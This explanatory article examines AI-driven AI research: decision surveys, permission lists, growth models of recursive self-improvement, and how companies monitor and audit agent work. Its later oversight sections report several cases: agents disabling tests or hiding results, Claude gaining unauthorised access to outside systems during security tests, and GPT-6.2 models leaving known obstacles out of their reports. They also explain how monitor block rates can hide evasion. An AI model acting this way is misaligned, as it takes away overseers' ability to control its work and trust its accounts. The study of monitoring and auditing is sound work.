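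Evidence on larger choices is limited and less favourable to AI. In an August 2026 study co-written by Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, agents failed to carry out open-ended research by themselves. Clubic reports that they dropped promising leads too early and neglected outside feedback. But the study assessed only two agent-written papers, and Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledge that its design was partly subjective.

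METR concluded in the autumn that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic repeats this finding in his response to the assessment, which ETV Bharat reprints. The finding fits the separate tests, in which AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. It may not hold for long, since METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon," as quoted by The Indian Express. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and says it is making strong progress.

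A company could follow this change by tracing each improvement in a new model to whoever proposed it. Anthropic has at least some of the data, since the records it gave METR credited progress to particular members of staff, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A natural next step would be to credit AI systems too. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting by frontier companies of how much improvement comes from AI's ideas, and no publicly known system that set its own research agenda or designed its successor.

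### A survey for each major decision

Conversations leave a poor record of who shaped a decision, so Chan and colleagues propose a short survey of the people who made it. They would complete one for each high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. Respondents would tick everything AI did, such as supplying options, analysis or recommendations, drafting the decision memo, or raising a concern that changed the decision. They would also rate how crucial AI was to the decision and describe any oversight of it.

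The survey distinguishes decisions made mostly by AI from those made by people, even when the same research lead signs the approval form for both. In one case, she chooses between two designs that her team has argued over for weeks, and AI writes up the choice. In another, AI proposes three designs, analyses them and recommends one, and she accepts it.

Companies already require approval for decisions like these, so they could add the questions to the existing forms and get answers while staff still remember the details. They would first have to define "high-stakes". A fixed rule, such as including every run above a set share of the month's computing power, would stop staff from leaving out awkward cases.

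The answers would still be subjective, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations. Researchers may also forget that an idea came from an agent. Checking a sample of answers against agent logs would catch some of these errors. The survey also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. If people adopt poor recommendations from AI, its part in decisions will rise without making progress any faster.

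### What AI may do without approval

A permission list records what a company allows its AI systems to do. For each action, it gives the level of human review the company requires, if any, and notable exceptions. For example, agents might be free to edit research code and launch small trials, but need one person's approval to change production code and two people's approval to start a large training run.

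Dated versions of the list would show when AI gained authority over each action. The list may give earlier warning than the survey, because a company normally has to permit an action before agents can take it routinely. If the largest run that agents could start without approval grew from 100 chips in January to 10,000 in June, outsiders would learn something important even before agents had used the new limit.

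Practice can differ from policy. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. An agent may also have passwords or access rights that let it do things the list forbids. This is a serious possibility because research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, as Sarma and colleagues point out. A company should therefore check the list against the agents' real access rights and measure how long people spend on each approval. If the median approval of a large run takes 40 seconds, requiring a human signature provides very little oversight.

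Wider permissions don't always mean greater danger, since letting AI restart failed jobs on its own may be safer if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Chan and colleagues also note that the right level of detail is hard to choose. "May modify code" is too vague to be useful, but an entry for every program would make it impossible to compare companies.

### When a person signs off a recipe that nobody could improve

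Suppose an AI system devises the entire recipe for its successor, and no person at the company could have made it better. A research lead spends an afternoon reading the recipe and approves it without changes. Her review has no effect on the model the company trains, but by the strict definition this isn't full recursive self-improvement, because a person took part.

On the ladder, this case counts as AI designing the recipe and a person deciding to launch the run. A company should report the two facts separately because they bear on different concerns. The lead barely affects the pace of progress, since the design work is fully automated and she adds only an afternoon's delay. Her part could still be important for human control, provided that she would recognise a dangerous recipe and has the power to refuse it. She might be able to do that without being able to improve a good recipe, just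 as a restaurant inspector can close a kitchen without being a better cook than the chef.

A person's part in training a model should be measured by what it could change. Her signature alone doesn't show this, and neither does a long series of approvals. If she approved 40 training recipes in a row, they may all have been good, or she may have stopped reading after the tenth.

A company can test whether people still improve the recipes by having researchers edit copies of a sample of AI's proposals, then training small models on both versions. If the edited version scores higher seven times out of ten in a large enough sample, the researchers' edits still help. If it scores higher only about half the time, their edits no longer raise the score, though they might still improve the model in ways the score doesn't measure or prevent faults that appear only in a much larger run.

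## Whether faster progress feeds on itself

Even if a company's AI systems could write better training recipes than any of its researchers, its models might still improve at the same pace every year. Progress speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

### A simple growth model

Economists study this contest with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Let A stand for software quality, measured by how little training compute a company needs to reach a given level of capability. If it needs half as much as before, A has doubled. The model is:

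growth rate of A = constant × (research input)^λ × A^(−β)

Research input includes people, agents and experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra input speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

If research input stays the same, A's growth slows because the easy improvements run out. AI can change this if better software makes better AI researchers. In the simplest case, research input rises in step with A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

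If λ − β is 0.1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, about 1.07, and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If λ − β is −0.15, the growth rate falls by about 10% with each doubling, and the next one takes about 11% longer.

A one-off discovery raises the constant in the formula but doesn't change the exponents. Suppose company X takes a year to double A and has a λ − β of 0.1. Company Y has a λ − β of −0.15 and also used to take a year, but a new training method has just doubled its pace.

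| Doubling of A | Company X (months) | Company Y (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Third | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| Fourth | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Fifth | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Sixth | 8.5 | 10.1 |

Y finishes four doublings in 28 months and X needs 43, so anyone looking only at pace would worry about the wrong company. Burtsev (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a similar model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. A system can start to amplify itself before it visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification.

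Taken literally, the model implies that X would complete infinitely many doublings in about 15 years. No real company could do that, so the exponents must change at some point, and an estimate of them is valid only for the period it comes from.

### The economics of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend Jones's model one piece at a time. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it so differently, and instead ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Two of the nine authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR.

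| Model | What it adds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Human researchers and existing software | Progress slows unless research effort keeps growing |
| Baseline | AI capability, which depends on software and training compute | Better software makes more capable AI, which improves the software faster |
| Bottlenecks | Experiment compute, computing power for agents, and data | The loop weakens if one of these runs short |
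| Narrow and broad skills | A split between skill at AI research and skill at other work | Research can accelerate with little effect on the economy |
| Two kinds of algorithm | AI that can improve only one of them | Progress spurts and then stalls |
| Economic feedback | Income from better AI, which pays for chips and data | A loop that is too weak by itself may become strong enough |

The spurt is easy to mistake for a lasting feedback loop. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second process's computing tenfold reduces the total from 100 hours to 55. Another tenfold cut reduces it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. A year of rapid gains could therefore end when the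 easily checked improvements run out.

In the version that they try to fit to data, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- how strongly research effort responds to more capable models;
- how strongly model capability responds to better software.

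The first is the same as λ/β in Jones's model. If the other two multiply to 1, research effort rises in step with software quality, and the condition is again that λ is larger than β.

### A rough estimate of its strength

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third quantity from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

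How much each point actually adds to research effort is the least certain of the three. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff estimated in the spring, each point has added about 9% (1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4). That is below the required 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet.

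This conclusion could easily be far off in either direction. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2–4% per point. The loop would then have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

But the tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate of a tenfold gain per year across all stages of training. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so a true fourfold uplift would be enough.

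An average over 16 points also hides any recent strengthening. Self-reported uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's latest internal model. At face value, that would pass the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart, but the staff polls are too weak to support that conclusion. A gain in staff productivity also raises total research effort by less, because research needs computing power too.

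Spending offers another way to estimate the response. If a company divides its budget to get the most research, the response is roughly agents' share of research spending multiplied by a number that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. Agents would have to account for at least half of the spending to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

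### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The main objection to a self-sustaining loop is that compute for experiments is scarce. New training methods have to be tested even when AI designs them, so a company with enough chips to test ten good ideas gains little from having a thousand. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%.

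The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work faster and never stop, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Suppose automation multiplies a company's research labour by 50 while its experiment compute stays the same, and the two start out equally important. Research then goes about seven times faster if the elasticity is 1, but less than twice as fast if it is 0.5. At 0.5, no amount of extra thinking could more than double the original speed.

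Researchers have tried to measure this elasticity from changes in the relative cost of labour and computing at AI companies, but their results were inconclusive. Less direct evidence suggests that experiments matter a great deal. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pre-training methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. If the best improvements work only in large runs, AI can't find and test them on a fixed stock of chips.

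METR has also tested how much agents can speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as they spend more money. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding more, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' result comes from a single run, and it may not apply to newer problems because people had already worked heavily on this program.

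Another explanation for the evidence from large runs is that companies have had more computing power every year, which gave them good reason to look for methods that exploit it. A company with a fixed supply could look harder for methods that work in small runs, as university labs already do. Better thinking can also make each experiment more useful, for example by catching a bug before the run starts or stopping a hopeless trial early.

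In practice, the compute available for experiments also grows. The world's stock of AI chips increases by a factor of about 3.3 a year, which could keep progress fast for years. But if progress would slow without the new chips, AI isn't sustaining the acceleration by itself, unless income from better models pays for the chips.

Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to beating the best people within a few years. He says both fields reward persistence and have answers that a computer can check. The comparison is good for small problems, such as speeding up a piece of code. It is weaker for training methods, because testing one at full size may take thousands of chips for weeks, far more computation than checking a formal proof.

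A lack of data could also slow progress. AI can generate programming and mathematics problems, check the answers and train on the correct ones. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that models will probably need new methods to learn from fewer examples. Without them, companies might have to collect real-world data for each new kind of work. In that case, AI research could accelerate well before medicine or manufacturing.

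### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, made the best-known sceptical estimate in September 2026. The loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, according to Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and stronger still to run away. He relies heavily on OpenAI's figures for its own research. Compared with earlier levels:

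- researchers used 124 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write;
- engineers shipped about seven times as much code;
- researchers ran 1.6 times as many experiments each as the 2025 average.

If the extra tokens caused all of the extra experiments, each doubling of token use added only about 7% more experiments. Naam also points out that 1.6 times as many experiments doesn't mean 1.6 times as much progress.

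These returns diminish steeply, but partly because agent use started from a low base. A researcher who barely used agents last year can use 124 times as many tokens without having handed over 124 times as much work. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments got better. On the other hand, some of the 1.6-fold increase may be due to OpenAI's extra computing power.

Naam's other main evidence is how well OpenAI's agents do research tasks without human help. They completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of only about 15 minutes. Their results in July were no better than the average for the year so far. METR's benchmark had put the 80% threshold at three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

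This shows that models are still far from doing research alone, but it is weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop. If a person spends five minutes rescuing an agent on a four-hour task, the company still saves most of the four hours. The success rate could also have stayed flat because researchers gave agents harder tasks as the models improved.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam considers whether companies could make up for these limits by running far more agents. He finds that large groups of agents solve many problems faster, but that adding agents helps much less with solving harder problems and may stop helping at all. That would make it hard to turn more computing power into better ideas.

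Naam and Cunningham's group may disagree less than their numbers suggest. Cunningham's formula gives a shortfall of less than twofold with Anthropic's fourfold uplift. With the lowest figure from METR's survey, the shortfall is about sevenfold, which is well within Naam's range. Much of the difference could therefore be due to different estimates of how much AI was helping researchers in 2026.

Naam had also argued that there was no sign of faster progress. METR found in November that Anthropic's index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which undercuts this claim for at least one company. The finding doesn't refute his estimate of the feedback loop, because company Y in the example above also doubled its pace. Noah Smith, the economist who publishes Noahpinion, is undecided. He notes that Naam's case depends on many assumptions, and he doubts that the answer matters much in practice,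 because even steady progress would soon make AI better than people at most things.

### METR's search for a bottleneck

METR considered whether algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data might stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. It concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and thezvi quotes its warning that "we are not confident in our current assessment." Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't see why METR's view changed.

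Even a confident finding wouldn't settle whether faster progress feeds on itself. In company Y, nothing blocks progress, but each doubling still takes 11% longer than the last. The forecast also covers only twelve months, so it wouldn't reflect a limit on chips or data that begins in 2028, even though such a limit could stop the loop.

Others think money explains more of Anthropic's progress than METR allows. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI, mentions critics who observe that the company's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out spending as an explanation, because the money may have gone to experiments. According to Noahpinion, economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. If so, a company could speed up its progress for years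 by spending more, then slow down when investors stopped funding the increases.

In a note about the paper for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that the evidence for each possible bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Measurements that could tell the cases apart

The growth model suggests two measurements. One is whether AI's help grows with each generation of models when computing power stays the same. A company could give similar teams the same research problems and a fixed pool of chips, with some teams using the newest model and others its predecessor, then compare how much each group improved training efficiency. Repeating this with every generation would show whether the advantage was growing, and keeping the pool fixed would rule out new chips as the cause.

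The other is whether the returns to experiments stay as high. If 1,000 trials produced a 20% efficiency gain last year and only 10% this year, improvements are getting harder to find. This comparison requires each trial to use the same amount of computing power, because many tiny experiments would make the returns appear to collapse.

Telling whether progress will speed up requires measuring both how much AI helps with research and how much research each improvement takes. Suppose a new model lets a team do 30% more effective research than its predecessor did, while each improvement has come to need 20% more research. Progress then speeds up by about 8%. If each improvement needs 40% more research instead, progress slows by about 7%, even though the new model helps more than the old one. Someone who measured only AI's help would be equally alarmed in both cases.

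Naam points out that OpenAI's data can't show what would happen if researchers went back to an older model. A company could measure how much the newer model contributes by having a few randomly chosen teams go back for a month. The teams would lose some research time, and people might resist, as METR found with its developers.

To help settle the dispute over experiment compute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Because this is expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. If the first two answers were small and the third large, thinking would be a poor substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their training efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending,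 and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

These tests would probably give an answer sooner than the capability index. If software efficiency triples every year, three doublings take about two years. By then, a company with a λ − β of 0.1 would be improving its software about 1.7 times as fast as a company that started at the same rate but had a λ − β of −0.15. After one doubling, the difference would be only about 20%, which is easy to miss when METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

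### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Each side can explain away the other's evidence, as Toner and colleagues warned in January 2026. OpenAI's figures, for example, fit both views. Naam sees 124 times as many tokens for 1.6 times as many experiments as evidence of sharply diminishing returns. Someone who expects an explosion could answer that people are still slowing the agents down, and that experiments will multiply once AI can run them from start to finish.

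METR's failure to find a bottleneck is open to the same dispute. Toner and colleagues point out that if nobody has seen a bottleneck, there may be none, or it may not have started to matter yet. They suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to setting strategy. If each step took less time than the one before, that would be evidence for the explosion. But much of the evidence about the last steps might arrive only shortly before full automation.

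Still, new evidence does change some minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project and several other forecasters moved their predictions earlier in light of METR's assessment. In response, critics pointed to the redactions and to Anthropic's spending on computing, as Toner and colleagues might have expected.

Both sides would find it harder to explain away results if they committed to their predictions in advance. Before a fixed-compute trial, for example, Naam and Patel could each write down how much more they expect the next two models to help researchers, and what result would change their minds.

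## Keeping human understanding and control of research done by AI

As AI does more of the research, the people responsible for it have to follow more work with less first-hand knowledge. Some proposals for slowing AI development depend on whether these people can keep up. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set limits based partly on measurements of their models, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. To keep such a commitment, a company would also have to measure how well it understands and monitors that behaviour.

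### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues divide oversight into understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI's work for errors. They define the gap as follows:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight demand is how much human understanding and control the research needs. Oversight capacity is how much the company could provide, given its staff's knowledge, their time and its monitoring tools. A company may provide less oversight than it could, because oversight costs money and slows research. For example, a company with twenty qualified reviewers may get very little oversight from them if it rewards them only for finishing their own projects.

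Oversight demand has no unit of measurement, and people disagree about how much delay is worth accepting for more safety. Chan and colleagues therefore look for changes in the oversight gap rather than estimate its size.

Automation can narrow the gap between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. AI agents leave more detailed records than people do, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. AI reviewers also don't get tired. AI may eventually make fewer mistakes than people, which would reduce the need for checking. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to review it, but they may spend that time making models more capable, which adds to that need.

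Automation can also widen the gap between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight people provide. Agents produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to check, and some of the results may be harder to understand. If each new model is a bigger jump than the last, a mistaken decision to train one has more serious consequences. A company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of its systems that they need to spot errors.

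There is some evidence for this loss of knowledge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which programmers learned a new software library. Those who worked with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Experienced researchers should lose less, because they already know their systems. But if agents rewrite much of a system every few months, everyone has to learn it again. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

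### Eight times the output, the same review hours

The eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic gives a realistic scale for the problem. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week and its reviewers have 50 hours to check them, or 30 minutes per change. Suppose also that 2% of the changes contain a serious fault, and a careful review catches 70% of these. Now suppose the team's output grows eightfold while the review hours stay the same.

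| Situation | Changes per week | Serious faults | Caught by AI | Caught by people | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| After: people check 100 changes at random | 800 | 16 | 0 | 1.4 | 14.6 |
| After: an AI reviewer checks everything first | 800 | 16 | 12.8 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

Output rises eightfold, but without an AI reviewer, missed faults rise 24-fold. The reviewers could look at all 800 changes, but they would have less than four minutes for each and would probably catch a smaller share of the faults. Even if they knew which 100 changes contained all 16 faults and reviewed only those, they would miss 4.8 faults, eight times as many as before.

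The AI reviewer in the table catches 80% of the faults, but the team still misses almost five times as many as it used to. To bring missed faults back down to 0.6 a week, the AI reviewer would have to catch about 96%. AI could also achieve this by writing better code, but it would have to make serious faults about 24 times rarer.

Bodkin and colleagues found signs of the same strain on human review in public code. They studied changes to shared programs at 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before,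 on 2.8 times as much code. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of changes.

A simple count of reviewed changes would not have shown most of this. Among ordinary contributors' changes with no sign of AI, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%. For the 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools, it fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects active throughout.

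A fall in comments can have harmless causes. An AI reviewer may have fixed the small problems before a person looked at the code, or the extra lines may be routine. Public projects also differ from the private ones at frontier companies. Bodkin and colleagues treat a fall as a reason to investigate, and they warn that steady numbers don't prove anyone understands the code.

### Anthropic's monitoring figures

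Frontier companies also use AI to watch their agents while they work. Anthropic's proposed measures of oversight are how much agent activity it monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags an agent's behaviour, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Mint and Business Today report the company's figures for August 2026:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
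| Agents at work at any one time on the most-used internal platform | About 30,000 |
| Decisions that the monitoring analysed | Over 1 billion in the month |
| Decisions blocked | About one in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards for further automated review | About 100,000 a week, or one to two per 1,000 |
| Highest-priority cases sent to people | About 50 a week |

An online monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. A second, offline system later reads transcripts of what the agents did. It can catch behaviour that develops slowly or involves several agents, and that might look harmless when each action is viewed alone.

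A block rate of one in 47,000 comes to more than 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or almost 700 a day. People see far fewer cases than that. The offline system flags 100,000 transcripts a week, from which only 50 cases reach a person. If it flags one to two transcripts per 1,000, it must process 50 to 100 million a week.

Staff can study fifty cases properly, but that number may reflect how many they have time for rather than how many are serious. If the system wrongly ranks a serious case sixtieth, nobody may read it. Sending staff every case would not help either. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes security analysts overwhelmed by thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Automated checking can also be expensive, since one kind of real-time filter can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model.

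### What a low block rate can mean

The block rate depends on how agents behave and on how well the monitor works:

block rate = (share of actions that are harmful × share of those caught) + (share that are harmless × false-alarm rate)

Two companies could publish the same block rate even if one let through far more harmful actions. Suppose that at each company, agents take a billion actions a month and the monitor blocks 21,000, with no false alarms. At the first company, agents attempt 21,000 harmful actions and the monitor blocks them all. At the second, agents attempt 210,000 and the monitor blocks a tenth, so 189,000 go ahead.

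A low block rate shows that the monitor rarely interrupts the work, so the company has little reason to switch it off. It also rules out agents constantly attempting things the monitor recognises as dangerous. But most decisions an agent makes are probably trivial, such as opening a file, and these keep the rate low however the agent behaves when the stakes are high. The rate also depends on the rules. If a company adds actions to its permission list, agents may trigger fewer blocks without behaving any better.

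A company can estimate the share of harmful actions its monitor catches by telling an AI system to attempt sabotage and counting how often the monitor stops it. Chan and colleagues call this oversight red-teaming. If the monitor stops 40 of 50 realistic attempts, its catch rate is about 80% for that kind of sabotage, though it may be much lower for kinds that nobody thought to try. METR, an outside evaluator, has tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents.

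A monitor also can't block anything in traffic that doesn't pass through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The filters would have recorded no blocks there during that time, whatever people asked for. The monitors on Anthropic's research agents are separate, but they could fail in the same way. A company should therefore work out its coverage from an independent list of everywhere its models run, because a monitor's logs leave out the places where it isn't running.

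### Safety's share of research computing

In July, safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven work. These shares offer a rough check on whether safety research is keeping up with automation. Anthropic calls both estimates conservative and notes that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

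The higher share in AI-driven work is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that safety research isn't being left behind as agents take over. However, the figures cover only one week, and safety teams may have had more tasks that suited agents. They also don't show how much of the computing power went to research that would help people oversee agents, rather than to other safety problems such as misuse by customers.

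Computing power for safety research can fall behind the amount of AI work that needs checking, even if safety's share of computing stays constant. Suppose a company's research computing doubles in a year and safety keeps its 6% share. Safety computing also doubles, but if agents now do four times as much work that needs checking, the company has half as much safety computing per unit of that work.

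### Comprehension audits

None of these figures shows whether anyone at the company understands the research. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly with comprehension audits, in which staff have to explain their work much as a student defends a thesis. The process has six stages:

1. Auditors, preferably from outside, join the company for an extended period. They need the knowledge of an expert in the field, and the company trains them as it would train new technical staff.
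2. They follow code changes, experiments and planned releases, and look for signs of falling attention, such as fewer review comments.
3. They choose pieces of work to audit, some because they look risky and some at random. One piece might be a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and hundreds of agents may have worked on it.
4. They study the records, call the responsible staff to a meeting at short notice, question them for up to about 90 minutes and grade their answers.
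5. The company deals with any failure or appeals to a review board.
6. The board looks for trends across audits and updates the rules.

Staff must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. They must also know the findings and analysis well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. Somebody on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no one person has to know everything. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions, and they must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work.

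Without the last rule, people could approve work blindly and study it the night before the audit. Auditors also look for records from the time of the decision, and they can ask unplanned questions if an answer sounds rehearsed.

Teams can pass, pass with conditions or fail. A team fails if it shows one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about an important part of the work. The team must then stop developing the work, and the company must stop releasing anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. If failures continue, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. These penalties fall on the organisation, and Bodkin and colleagues would forbid managers to punish individuals for poor answers.

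A company doesn't need to audit everything. If staff would fail on a fraction f of all the work, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)^n. This gives the number of audits needed:

| Share of work that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

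These numbers barely depend on how much research the company does. Seventeen audits would probably reveal a 25% failure rate whether the company produced 1,000 pieces of work or 8,000, so audits can keep up with an eightfold rise in output much better than line-by-line review can. But sampling will probably miss a single dangerous piece of work, and it gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Two failures in 22 random audits would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 29%.

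Nobody has tried the audits at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time to set up access and train the auditors. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately to see whether they agreed. If the auditors found no gaps, the company still wouldn't know whether its staff understood everything or the questions were too easy. Outside auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them or can end their access.

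Understanding the work doesn't guarantee that it is right. The proposed rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, so a team could pass by clearly explaining a bad decision. But if senior staff can't explain how they made their last training recipe, the company has good reason to doubt that their approval meant anything.

### Counting defects and incidents

A company can also check its oversight with a defect retrospective, which examines how serious past faults in its research were, how long they took to find, and how much people and AI had each reviewed the work. A rising defect rate in lightly reviewed work would suggest that the company had cut back review too far.

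Because some defects are discovered late, such figures can make recent work look better than it is. Suppose agents introduce 40 serious defects every month, and the company finds 10 of them that month and another 10 in each of the next three. At the end of August, it knows of 40 defects from May, 30 from June, 20 from July and 10 from August. A chart of these numbers would seem to show quality improving quickly, although it had not changed. The company could avoid this by comparing only the defects it found within 30 days of each change.

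Comparing defect counts across levels of review can also mislead. Companies tend to review the riskiest work most carefully, so heavily reviewed work may have more known defects than work that nobody checked. A fairer test is to take a random sample of lightly reviewed changes, review them again thoroughly and count the defects the first review missed.

Subversion incidents are cases in which AI works against the research process, for example by disabling a test or hiding a result. They should be much rarer than ordinary defects, and even one may deserve a full investigation. Chan and colleagues expect counting them to take less effort than defect retrospectives. But staff have to decide whether an agent broke a test deliberately or by mistake, and the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

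An investigation by Anthropic shows how much the count of incidents depends on the search. In July 2026, after using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. The count rose by a third because Anthropic examined more transcripts, not because Claude's behaviour had changed. A company can therefore look worse than others because it searched more thoroughly.

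Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose one finds 20 incidents and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. The second search found 60% of the incidents that the first did, so its 15 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 25. Together the searches found 23, leaving about two undiscovered. This works only if the searches have different weaknesses. If both rely on the same AI model, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low.

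### Records that AI writes itself

Searches, audits and retrospectives depend on records, many of which AI now writes. Ordinary software produces some records, such as when a job started or which files it changed. Others are an agent's own account of what it did and why, which may leave something out whether or not the agent means to mislead.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might fail to open one of five test files, score a model on the other four and report only the average. The score would be accurate for those four, but the researcher would wrongly believe that it covered all five. Somebody could find the omission by comparing the report with the computer's file log.

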